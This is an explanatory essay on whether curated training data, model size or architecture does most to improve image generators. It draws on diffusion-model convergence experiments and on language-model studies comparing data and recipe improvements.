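# Does training-data curation matter more than model size or architecture for image generators?

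## What does it mean to say that data, not size or design, makes an image generator good?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a new picture. It learns to do this by training on millions or billions of captioned images. To make a better generator, developers can improve those images and captions, enlarge the network or redesign it, but they disagree about which of these improves the pictures most. James Betker, posting as jbetker (2023), gave one of the bluntest answers in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, arguing that the data alone determine how good the results are.

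Betker wrote the post in June 2023, after almost a year at OpenAI. By the time the company released its image generator DALL-E 3 that September, Betker had worked on it for a little over a year. Over many training runs, Betker noticed how similar the results were. Given the same dataset and long enough training, Betker reported, large convolutional networks produce the same images as vision transformers, despite their quite different designs. Betker concluded that neither a network's design nor its training settings explain how it behaves: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." On this view, a name like ChatGPT or Claude really refers to a dataset.

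The post is five paragraphs long and contains no measurements, but people still repeat it as a slogan. The excerpt on the programmer Simon Willison's blog omits the post's closest thing to evidence, two sentences comparing particular kinds of image generator.

The claim also has conditions that the slogan leaves out. It covers only models "with enough weights and training time", which excludes small networks and large ones that stopped training early. Weights, or parameters, are a network's adjustable numbers, and their count is the model's size. Size is therefore a minimum requirement in Betker's account. Design matters too, because Betker describes everything other than the data as a means of delivering computing power efficiently, and efficiency saves money.

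### How an image generator works

Mage-Flow, which Microsoft released in July 2026, is a fairly typical generator. Microsoft's team describes its three parts in *Mage-Flow* (2026).

The autoencoder compresses images: its encoder turns a picture into a small grid of numbers, called latents, and its decoder turns the grid back into a picture. Mage-Flow's grid has 1/16 the height and width of the picture, so an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes 64 by 64 cells with 128 numbers in each. Compression saves computing power because the main network relates every cell to every other, and that part of its work grows with the square of the number of cells, according to AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Sangwu Lee of the image company Krea. But detail that the autoencoder loses can't be recovered. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues say they rejected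 one high-compression autoencoder because it put "a hard upper limit" on how much fine detail their model could draw.

The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. Microsoft's team used Qwen3-VL, an existing model for language and images, as the encoder and did not change its parameters during training.

The denoiser does the drawing, and in Mage-Flow it has 4 billion parameters. For each training example the computer takes the latents *z* of a real image, draws random noise *ε* of the same shape, picks a number *t* between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

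zₜ = (1 − t)·z + t·ε

At *t* = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The denoiser receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the encoded caption, and predicts *z* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the image. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error of that prediction across the dataset. This version of the procedure is called flow matching. It is a close variant of the older diffusion model, which also learns to remove noise but mixes it in on a different schedule.

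When the noise is heavy, many different pictures could have produced the same noisy input. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then an average over all the training images that fit the caption and that input. This average depends on the data and not on the network, which gives Betker's claim some theoretical support. However, a network that computed the average perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Anything new in a generator's pictures comes from the network's errors in approximating that average, and those errors may well depend on its design.

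To make a picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it in steps (20 of them for the standard Mage-Flow model). At each step it usually makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

v = v_without + w·(v_with − v_without)

Practitioners call this guidance. A larger *w* makes the picture match the prompt more closely and tends to reduce variety, so the same trained network can give quite different results at different values of *w*.

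Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, Mage-Flow trained on 1.2 billion images at 256 by 256 pixels, then 600 million at about 512 and 300 million at about 1024. Fine-tuning then used 150 million more strictly selected images. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, other models scored the generator's pictures, and training made it more likely to produce pictures like the high-scoring ones.

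Unlike diffusion models, autoregressive generators represent an image as a sequence of tokens and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Betker included them in the claim, writing that they produce the same images as diffusion.

### What curation involves

Microsoft's team began with about 10 billion pairs of image and text and kept about 1.3 billion. That is a retention rate, the share of the raw pool that survives filtering and the removal of duplicates, of 13 percent. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, a public dataset from the company Jasper, kept roughly 3 percent: about 90 million real images out of 2.9 billion pairs. Discarding images is only part of the work. Curation takes in every deliberate choice about training data, and these operations make up most of it:

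- Filtering discards examples that fall below a threshold on some measure of quality. Mage-Flow's team required an aesthetic score (a model's prediction of how attractive people would find an image) of at least 4.5 in the first stage of pretraining, and raised the bar to 6.5 for fine-tuning.
- Removing duplicates keeps one copy of each picture. Aubin and colleagues compared numerical fingerprints that change little when someone crops or flips an image, treated pairs with a similarity above 0.75 as copies, and dropped 5.22 million images in this step alone.
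- Balancing subjects stops common ones from crowding out rare ones. Krea's team sorted images into nested clusters by content and sampled from the clusters so that unusual subjects stayed in.
- Recaptioning replaces the text found with web images by descriptions that a model writes. One diagram in MONET came with a single line about the three basic organs of a plant. Its new captions mention the pink flower, the magnified root hairs, the brown soil and the labels.
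- Mixing sources sets how much of the training set comes from where. About 13 percent of MONET consists of pictures made by three other image generators.
- Picking a fine-tuning set decides what the model trains on last. Krea's team used a small collection, chosen by hand for particular visual domains.

Developers who curate with equal care can make opposite choices. Krea's team excluded all AI-generated images from pretraining because they found that even a small share biased the model's output. They also distrust the kind of quality-score filter that Mage-Flow's team relied on, because it can reject a photograph that was blurred on purpose. They use quality scores only to remove extremely poor images.

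A good picture can still be bad training data. AI Engineer gives the example of a painting photographed on a white wall, with a caption that describes the painting but not the wall. A model trained on enough such pairs will produce a painting on a wall when asked for a painting. Which data is "better" therefore depends on what the developer wants the generator to do.

### What counts as a good generator

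People want at least four things from a generator: pictures that look good, pictures that show what the prompt asked for, variety between one attempt and the next, and a grasp of rare subjects as well as common ones. These can come apart. In the talk, Lee showed what two models made of the prompt "burning skull". Krea's own model gave four dissimilar pictures. The other, which the slide labelled ChatGPT 2, gave four orange skulls in much the same pose, each of them perfectly acceptable. (Krea sells variety, so the company had every reason to pick that prompt.)

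Human preference tests come closest to measuring overall quality. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article about the launch of one such test, describes a site that sends the same prompt to two randomly chosen models and asks a visitor which picture reflects it better. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* converts these blind votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 74 points, the gap between first and second place in one 2026 listing, means winning about 60 percent of the votes. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, so GPT Image 2's drop from 1339 in that listing to 1171 in a later one from Artificial Analysis does not show that its pictures got worse. Since each vote compares only one pair of pictures, the ratings don't penalize a model for a lack of variety, such as producing four identical skulls.

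FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, does respond to lost variety. It passes a large batch of generated images and a large batch of real ones through a recognition network, and summarises each batch by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the network's internal features. The score is the distance between the two summaries:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Aubin and colleagues trained six small-scale models on mixtures of real and AI-generated images. FID, for which lower is better, stayed between 7.2 and 8.3 as long as at least a quarter of the images were real. With no real images, FID rose to 15.0, and a separate measure of how much pictures from the same prompt differ fell from 0.59 to 0.47. FID does not measure whether any single picture matches its prompt.

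GenEval tests whether a model follows short prompts about everyday objects. An object detector checks whether each image has the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The overall score is an average, so it can hide large differences between tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model that Aubin and colleagues trained on MONET scores 0.74 overall, with a perfect 1.00 for single objects but 0.35 for placing objects correctly relative to each other. DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts, and a vision-language model answers questions about whether each detail is present. The MONET model scores 85.56 out of 100 on this benchmark.

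Neither benchmark measures beauty or variety, and none of these tests covers rare subjects. The closest is a check of the training set, in which Krea's team searched their captions for each of about 5 million concepts from Wikipedia. That shows what the model had a chance to learn. Lee said in the talk that he did not know how much the procedure had helped. Curation can also raise a score without improving the pictures, so a result on any one of these measures is weaker evidence than it seems.

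### Three claims in one slogan

People who repeat Betker's line may mean any of three things:

1. Models trained on the same data converge on the same output.
2. Better data reach a given quality with less computing power.
3. The next dollar is best spent on data.

The post claims only convergence, which is about where training ends up. The word "enough" makes this claim hard to refute, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the network was too small or the training too short. To test it, someone has to specify a network size and a training length, then measure how similar the pictures are.

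Design would still matter if different architectures converged on the same pictures, because one might need ten times the computing power of another. Convergence also doesn't show that curation is worth its cost. It implies that a different dataset gives a different model, but not that anyone knows how to choose a better dataset.

Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, which are individual arithmetic operations. They can express an improvement as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. In an invented example, if a model needs 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs to reach a certain GenEval score when trained on raw data and 10²¹ when trained on filtered data, the filter has a multiplier of 3. Improvements to a model's design can be measured the same way, so they can be compared with improvements to its data.

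Engineering can save a lot of training time. Microsoft's team cut the time of each training step by a factor of 2.48 with a lighter autoencoder and better low-level code, without changing the data. This lowers the cost of training, but the figure isn't strictly a compute multiplier because it measures speed on a given machine rather than the FLOPs needed to reach a given quality.

Whether a team should spend more on data depends on what it already has, which could be a carefully cleaned dataset and a tiny model, or the reverse. Curation also uses computing power. Building MONET took about 175,000 GPU-hours, 79 percent of them for recaptioning, and a fair comparison has to count those hours as part of the investment in data. But a good collection remains useful after the code that first used it is gone, as AI Engineer points out, so a developer can spread that investment over several models.

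### The case for computing power

The best-known argument against this emphasis on human selection is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which predates Betker's post. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Chess researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a machine relying on massive search beat the world champion. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

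Sutton concludes from these cases that building in human knowledge always helps at first and pleases the researcher, but the gains later plateau, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from methods that can use far more computation. The two approaches need not conflict in principle, but they compete for researchers' time.

Sutton's essay is about methods and does not discuss training-data curation, so applying it here is an extrapolation. Still, much curation looks like what Sutton warned against. Someone decides that an aesthetic score of 4.5 is acceptable and 4.4 is not, or that a watermark spoils a picture. Lee said that 30 to 40 in-house classifiers, heuristics and filters went into Krea 2. If the pattern Sutton described holds, a larger model with more training will one day handle the unfiltered data without curation, and may learn something from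 the images that the filters removed.

However, much curation is now done by learned models running at scale. Krea's team uses a large vision-language model to label examples, then trains a small classifier to apply the same judgment to billions of images. Recaptioning is almost entirely computation. These methods are hard to place in Sutton's distinction between using computation and building in human knowledge. Similarly, when Patel asked about large language models in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether they are an instance of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they also build in a lot of human knowledge. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

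Neither Betker nor Sutton thinks that clever network design matters much in the end. They differ over human choices about data, and partly over the time horizon. Sutton grants that if available computation stayed constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A developer with a fixed budget and a deadline is in roughly that position.

### What a test has to hold fixed

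Finished products differ in too many ways to show whether data, size or design matters most. On 29 November 2026 the highest-ranked open model in the art category of Arena (2026), another voting site, was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1. It has 7 billion parameters, according to Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, whereas Alibaba's earlier Qwen-Image had 20 billion. Better data, better design or better reinforcement learning could each explain how a smaller model reached the top, and the ranking cannot show which did. Comparing models of the same size helps little. Mage-Flow's fast version and the MONET model both have about 4 billion parameters and score 0.88 and 0.74 on GenEval, but they differ in their data, architecture and later training stages.

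To isolate the effect of the data, an experimenter has to keep the architecture, number of parameters, optimizer, training compute and all other training settings the same. Guidance and the number of sampling steps also have to match when the models are tested. Filtering can also change how often a model sees each image. If a filter keeps 10 percent of a billion images and both models train on a billion examples, the model trained on the full set sees each image once, while the model trained on the filtered set sees each image ten times. The second model has cleaner images but has also had more chance to memorise them.

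Aubin and colleagues came close to this design. They trained their 4-billion-parameter model once on the curated MONET set and once on 103.8 million images drawn at random from the raw pool. The model trained on MONET scored higher on GenEval, image-text match and aesthetics. Both sets had the same number of images, so the difference can't be due to one set being repeated more often in training. But the sets differed in filtering, duplicates and sources, so we can't tell which of these caused the improvement. Some aesthetic gain was also to be expected, because the team had already removed images with aesthetic scores below 5.0 from its two largest sources. And because the team tested only one model size, we can't compare the effect of data with the effect of size.

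To isolate the effect of size or design, researchers need to change only the network and keep the images, captions and compute the same. Even then, the data behind the models can still differ. Replacing one pretrained text encoder with another counts as a change in architecture, but it also changes the model's data, because each encoder reflects what it learned from its own training set.

Comparing curated and uncurated data at a single compute budget cannot decide between Betker and Sutton, because both can accept that curated data give better results when compute is scarce. The experimenter has to repeat the comparison with increasing compute. If Sutton's pattern extends to curation, the advantage of the curated set should shrink. If Betker is right, longer training brings each model closer to its own dataset, so the difference between a good dataset and a poor one should persist or even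 grow.

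## Do different models trained on the same data produce the same images?

Betker reported convergence as an observation from many training runs, without pictures or measurements. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a proper test in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, which first appeared in 2023, the same year as Betker's post.

Image generators start from random noise, so two models will normally produce different pictures even if they have learned the same thing. Zhang and colleagues removed that difference by giving every model the same starting noise and using deterministic samplers, which add no further randomness. Each starting noise therefore leads to one picture per model. A separate network, built to detect copied images, rated how similar two models' pictures were. The reproducibility score is the share of 10,000 starting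 noises for which that similarity is above 0.6.

The main comparison covers seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Six use some form of U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it. The seventh is a vision transformer. The models also differ in their training, their sampling and the way they add noise. Even so, the two least similar models scored 0.7, and in a wider comparison of 20 configurations every pair scored above 0.6.

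This is good evidence for what Betker wrote about convolutional networks and transformers, at least for tiny pictures. It doesn't show that the models are identical, because a score of 0.7 means three pairs in ten fail the test, and models with similar architectures agreed more often than models with different ones. A copy detector is also meant to recognise a picture after someone has altered it, so a pair can pass even if one picture is somewhat sharper than the other.

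Agreement was weaker when the team used the same models to fill in a missing square in a photograph. U-Nets still agreed with each other, but the score between U-Nets and transformers dropped noticeably, to below 0.3 for one photograph. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the filling-in method uses the slope of the denoiser as well as its output, and because it feeds the denoiser inputs unlike those it saw in training. Two networks that agree on ordinary inputs can therefore still differ on unfamiliar ones.

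### Why other kinds of generator don't match

Zhang and colleagues found no such agreement in two older kinds of generator, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs). A GAN is trained to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones, and a VAE is trained to rebuild pictures from short random codes. The team concluded that these models had not learned the distribution of the data properly.

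Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, give a less damning explanation, which is that the random codes in a GAN or VAE have no preferred orientation. Rotating the whole space of codes and adjusting the network to match leaves the model's collection of pictures unchanged, but each code now produces a different picture. Two GANs could therefore be equally good and cover the same range of pictures but still score close to zero.

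So a low score for GANs doesn't refute Betker. This test also can't settle Betker's claim that autoregressive models produce the same images as diffusion models, because an autoregressive model normally makes a long series of random choices, one per token, and has no single starting noise to share with a diffusion model. Testing that claim would require comparing whole collections of pictures.

### What the ideal denoiser computes

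Part of the reason why diffusion models agree is the average over training images that minimises a denoiser's error, and a short derivation makes it exact. Suppose that training adds noise to a clean image *y* in the simplest way:

x = y + σε

Here *ε* is random noise and *σ* is its strength. (Dividing Mage-Flow's mixture by 1 − *t* gives the same expression, with σ = t/(1 − t).) The denoiser receives *x* and *σ* and outputs a guess *D* at the clean image. For any given *x*, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

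E[‖y − D‖² | x] = ‖D − m‖² + (spread of y around m)

where *m* is the average of all the clean images that could have produced *x*, weighted by how probable each one is. The guess has no effect on the second part, so the best guess is *D* = *m*. With a training set of images y₁ to y_N, this comes to

D(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

and the weights add up to 1. The formula contains only the training images, the noise strength and the noisy input.

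A toy case with two "images", the numbers −1 and +1, shows how this works. The formula simplifies to

D(x) = tanh(x/σ²)

Suppose the noisy input is 0.5. If σ = 1, the original was +1 with probability 0.73 and −1 with probability 0.27, so the ideal output is 0.73 − 0.27, or about 0.46. If σ = 0.5, an input of 0.5 is much stronger evidence for +1, and the ideal output is about 0.96. A convolutional network and a transformer that both reach the optimum must give these outputs.

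To make a picture, the sampler lowers *σ* step by step and moves *x* toward the denoiser's output. In the toy case that output always has the same sign as *x*. Noise therefore ends at +1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below, whichever network computes the output.

### A perfect denoiser can only copy

The toy generator produces only −1 and +1. Likewise, the same kind of generator trained on real images produces only copies of its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the process as a feedback loop. As the noisy picture drifts toward one training image, that image gets more weight in the average, which pulls the picture closer still, until it becomes a copy.

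Zhang and colleagues trained models of different sizes on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10. When the training set was small relative to the network, the models reproduced their training images, and their outputs closely matched the formula. The team calls this the memorization regime. As they added images, agreement between models fell, then recovered in what they call the generalization regime, where the models agree on images that are not in the training set.

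Developers want the generalization regime, and there the models must be falling short of the formula in similar ways.

How a network differs from the ideal denoiser depends on its design. In the toy case, if a denoiser can only compute a straight line, the line with the smallest error is x/(1 + σ²). For an input of 0.5 at σ = 1, this gives 0.25 instead of the ideal 0.46. A sampler that follows this line produces numbers spread over a bell curve around zero. It can therefore produce new values such as 0.3, but most of its outputs look like neither training image.

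In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) prove that a linear denoiser always generates a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data. Changing the data therefore affects the output only if it changes the mean or covariance. To illustrate this, Levine and Weiss built one dataset with two clusters and another with three, and gave both the same mean and covariance. A linear denoiser produced the same output from both.

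### Predicting new pictures from data and design

Convolutional networks have two subtler limits. They compute each output pixel from a window of the input around it, and they apply the same weights at every position. The ideal formula compares whole images. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser possible under these two limits. It still computes a weighted average, but it averages small patches from the training images and weights them separately for each pixel. The result is a mosaic in which one corner can come from one training image and the opposite corner from another.

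Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect denoiser can generate only those two images, but a denoiser with a 3-by-3-pixel window can generate any pattern in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the 3-by-3 block around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

Kamb and Ganguli used the theory to compute pictures directly from the training images, without a trained denoiser. They fitted only the size of the window at each noise level to match real networks. They then compared the results with the pictures that real networks produced from the same starting noise. For ResNets, a standard kind of convolutional network, the predictions accounted for 90 to 96 percent of the pixel variation in the typical picture, depending on which of four small datasets they used. The theory also reproduced well-known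 mistakes, such as the three-legged trousers that networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes draw. These mistakes happen because the window is less than about five pixels wide in the last steps, so what is drawn in one part of the picture doesn't depend on how many legs there are elsewhere.

These predictions need both the data and some facts about the architecture. ResNets and U-Nets trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, produced different faces from the same noise. The ResNet's window covered at most 17 by 17 pixels of the 32 by 32 image, whereas the U-Net's could cover the whole image, and the U-Net's faces had a clearer structure.

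Many generators also use attention, which relates distant parts of an image to one another and so violates the theory's assumption of a limited window. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the theory accounted for 77 percent of the variation, compared with 48 percent for the perfect denoiser. Patches evidently still explain part of what these models produce, but Kamb and Ganguli do not yet have a full theory of what attention adds.

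Levine and Weiss supply the strongest evidence against Betker. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and started them all from the same noise:

| Change to the U-Net | Pictures |
|---|---|
| None (shrinks the image three times) | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Shrinks the image four times | Mostly copies of training faces |
| Shrinks the image twice | Badly distorted faces |
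| Fewer channels, so less capacity | Blurred faces |
| Circular padding, which joins opposite edges of the image | Pictures that ignore where features belong |

Betker's condition that a model have "enough weights" might exclude the blurred faces, but it doesn't exclude the last row, because circular padding leaves the number of weights unchanged. Circular padding is an odd choice for portraits, so a defender could fairly reply that Betker had sensible designs in mind. But the defender would be conceding a lot, because someone had to find out which designs are sensible.

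### Different photographs, nearly the same faces

A training set of 1,000 images is tiny, and models trained on more data produce more similar images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) showed this with a stricter test than Zhang's, training two U-Nets on sets of CelebA faces with no photograph in common and starting both from the same noise. With up to 100 faces per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the pictures resembled training faces but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that were in neither training set.

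The two networks did not always agree. In one example, they followed the same path until about halfway through denoising, then produced different faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used the same architecture within each comparison, so the experiment did not directly test whether different architectures produce the same images.

Still, it changes what "the dataset" can mean in Betker's claim. If two sets of photographs with no overlap give nearly the same model, then once there are enough photographs, the distribution they come from matters much more than the particular files. Replacing half of a large collection with similar images should then change the model very little, but curation that shifts the mix of subjects or styles could change it a lot.

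An experiment with scrambled faces shows that a large dataset is not enough by itself. Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random rearrangement for every face. This loses no information, so an ideal denoiser could put the pixels back, remove the noise and scramble them again, performing as well as it would on ordinary faces. The real network did much worse. Its design favours the smooth regions and continuous contours that scrambling destroys. This kind of built-in preference is called an inductive bias, and convergence on good pictures seems to depend on a match between it and the data.

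### The part that averages explain

Shared biases explain fairly easily why two U-Nets agree. It's less obvious why a U-Net should agree with a transformer. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of network on two separate sets of 30,000 faces and got similar pictures from all four models. They then compared these with the output of a linear denoiser, which uses only the average image *μ* and the covariance *Σ*, a record of how the pixels vary together:

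D(x) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ)

This crude formula predicted much of what the four networks generated. The toy case suggests why. Its version of the formula is the straight line x/(1 + σ²). For an input of 0.5, the line gives 0.40 at σ = 0.5, where the ideal denoiser gives 0.96, but at σ = 3 it gives 0.050, close to the ideal 0.055. Even a very simple denoiser is nearly right under heavy noise, which is when the sampler settles the broad layout of a picture. Two large random samples of faces have almost the same average and covariance, so models trained on them start sampling in the same direction.

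When Wang and colleagues split the faces so that the two halves had different averages or different amounts of variation, the models agreed much less.

Their paper also works out what happens when data are limited, using random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers. For the linear denoiser, training on *n* images of *d* numbers each has, on average, the same effect as raising the noise variance from σ² to a larger value κ, which solves

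κ = σ² + κ · (d/n) · tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹]

where tr is the average of the matrix's diagonal entries. When *n* is small compared with *d*, the denoiser treats faint variation as if it were noise and removes it, which pulls every face toward the average face. Fine detail is the faintest variation, so it takes the most images to learn consistently.

Real networks broadly behaved this way. As the training sets grew, the models' images became more alike in broad structure, while differences in fine detail stayed the same or even increased. But the differences were far larger than the linear theory predicts, and across 1,000 starting noises, the correlation between predicted and observed differences was only 0.33. The transformer also produced more consistent images than the U-Net at every dataset size from 300 to 30,000 images. Averages and covariances explain why different designs produce images with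 similar broad structure, but they leave much else unexplained.

### Evidence from Stable Diffusion

All of these experiments use small pictures and no text prompts. The closest evidence from full-scale generators concerns Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on images from the web. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) compared several released versions of Stable Diffusion and found that pictures from the same random seed, which determines the noise, looked much more alike than pictures from different seeds. They call this effect seed consistency. They first saw it when models they had trained independently on CIFAR-10 often produced indistinguishable pictures from the same seed.

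Zhang and colleagues measured this for versions 1.1 to 1.4, using one prompt, "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", with 1,000 starting noises and a looser similarity threshold of 0.4. Versions 1.3 and 1.4, which trained on the same images, scored 0.63. Versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which trained on different selections from one large collection, scored below 0.21 with one another. The scores were close to zero when the starting noises differed.

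This comparison can't show whether two different designs would converge at this scale. Versions 1.3 and 1.4, the pair trained on the same data, agreed most, which fits Betker's claim, but they also have the same architecture and both continued training from version 1.2. Even with this much in common, they failed a fairly lenient test for more than a third of the starting noises.

### The price of convergence

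Models that produce the same images at the end of training may have needed different amounts of training to get there. Kadkhodaie and colleagues made 1,000 passes over at most 100,000 small images of faces. Nobody could afford 1,000 passes over a billion large images, so a developer's budget determines when a commercial generator stops training. If one design learns faster than another, the two will differ at that point even if they would eventually have produced the same images.

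Design also affects how much a model costs to run. Two of Zhang's seven models make a picture in a single step, while others need many. The reproducibility score doesn't measure this difference, but it would matter to a company that serves millions of users.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the amount of data a model needs to produce new pictures instead of copying its training images also depends on the architecture, the subject and the resolution. Larger pictures needed more training images, although the number rose more slowly than the number of pixels. They tested pictures up to 160 by 160 pixels, with networks of up to 31 million parameters. Mage-Flow produces pictures with about 40 times as many pixels, using a denoiser more than 100 times as large, so we can't infer from these experiments how much data or training two such models would need to produce the same pictures.

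## Has better data or better model design done more for language models?

The experiments on small pictures show that data and design both affect what a generator draws, but they don't measure how much computing power either one saves. Researchers have measured this for language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The public record for image generators is less complete than the one for language models. Every year since 2019, developers have published a new open language model recipe, which includes the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and other training settings, but not the data. New public collections of text, called corpora, have appeared just as regularly, so anyone with enough computing power can train a model with one year's recipe on another year's corpus and see which change helps more.

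Millidge (2025), in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, proposed this experiment and strongly expected data to matter more. Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was objecting to forecasters who credit "algorithms" with all the progress that extra computing power can't explain. One of Millidge's examples is Qwen3, a 2025 Alibaba model that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which other models had written to teach commonly tested skills. Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child who arrives at an exam from the jungle, and Qwen3 to one drilled for that exam since birth. Llama 2 probably knows more about some subjects, such as obscure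 forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge.

The example is suggestive, but Qwen3's training set was also bigger, so Alibaba changed the amount of data and training as well as the kind of text. Millidge admitted to having no detailed evidence.

### Holding the recipe fixed

Half of the proposed experiment already existed in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that keeps the training recipe fixed and varies only the data. Participants all start with the same pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and can filter it, remove duplicates or mix in other sources. They then train a standard model at one of five scales, from 412 million to 7 billion parameters, and run 53 tests on it. Apart from random variation between runs, a higher score can only come from the data.

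The team ran 416 baseline experiments and found that filtering with a trained model was the key to a good dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on their best dataset scored 64 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Averaged over the 53 tests, this model did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less training compute. The comparison with Llama is less controlled than the benchmark itself, since Meta used a different recipe as well as different data.

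Later open projects, including Nemotron-CC, WebOrganizer and OLMo-2, drew on this work. But an experiment with a fixed recipe can't show how much a better recipe would have helped.

### Crossing six years of recipes with six years of text

Patel and Han published the full comparison in September 2026, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose one recipe and one corpus to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and repeated this at compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

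The recipes run from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to OLMo-2, a fully open model. Between those two models, researchers changed the optimizer, how the network represents word order, how it keeps its internal numbers in range, and its starting parameter values. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on crawls of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which documents would improve a model.

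The usual measure of a language model is its loss on unseen text, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Loss doesn't work for comparing training data, because a model trained on Reddit pages has an advantage at predicting similar pages. Patel and Han instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, and expressed the improvements as compute multipliers. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the multiplier was 12.0 for six years of improvements in data and 3.7 for six years of improvements in recipes.

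That looks like a clear win for data, by a factor of 3.24. But the two numbers don't combine as one might expect:

| Change | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Newer recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both together | 1.57 | about 15 |
| Product of the separate multipliers | 1.87 | about 44 |

If the two improvements were independent, a developer who adopted both would need 44 times less compute. Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57 a year comes to only 15 times less. Yet they also report that data and recipes hardly interact. A model that adds a fixed number of points for each corpus and each recipe explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores.

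Both findings can be true, because two improvements can add in test score without their compute multipliers multiplying. Suppose that at some compute budget the old recipe scores 30 on the old data. New data add 3 points, a new recipe adds 1.5, and the two together add the full 4.5. How much compute those points are worth depends on how fast each model's score drops as its budget shrinks. If the model with only new data loses 3 points for every tenfold cut, its compute can be cut tenfold before its score falls back to 30, so the multiplier for data is 10. If the model with only the new recipe loses points at the same rate, its multiplier is √10, or about 3.2.

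If the model with both improvements also lost 3 points with each tenfold cut in compute, it would take a 32-fold cut to erase its 4.5-point lead. But if its score is more sensitive to compute and drops by 4.5 points, a tenfold cut is enough, and the joint multiplier is 10 instead of 32.

Such a steeper curve might explain Patel and Han's numbers. The improvements may also overlap somewhat, which would be consistent with an 88 percent fit. Either way, the separate multipliers overstate what a developer gains from the second improvement. If we read them as changes from the 2019 starting point, a team that already uses modern data gains a factor of only about 1.25 from six years of better recipes (15 divided by 12.0). A team that already uses the modern recipe gains a factor of about 4 from modern data. Data improvements help more in either order, but by less than "12 times" suggests.

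### Why a small experiment is unkind to model design

The largest of these training runs is tiny by current standards. Training takes roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and a common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so 10¹⁹ FLOPs is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Image generators are trained with much more compute. Mage-Flow's pretraining took very roughly 5 × 10²² FLOPs, about 5,000 times as much as Patel and Han's largest run, if we treat each cell of its image grid as a token and assume the model saw each image once.

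Patel and Han warn that data quality might matter less for larger models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. They also think compute efficiency is the wrong measure of most work on recipes, which mainly made very large training runs possible. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, or the computers spend their time moving data instead of calculating. A recipe that prevents these problems may show no advantage on a model too small to have them.

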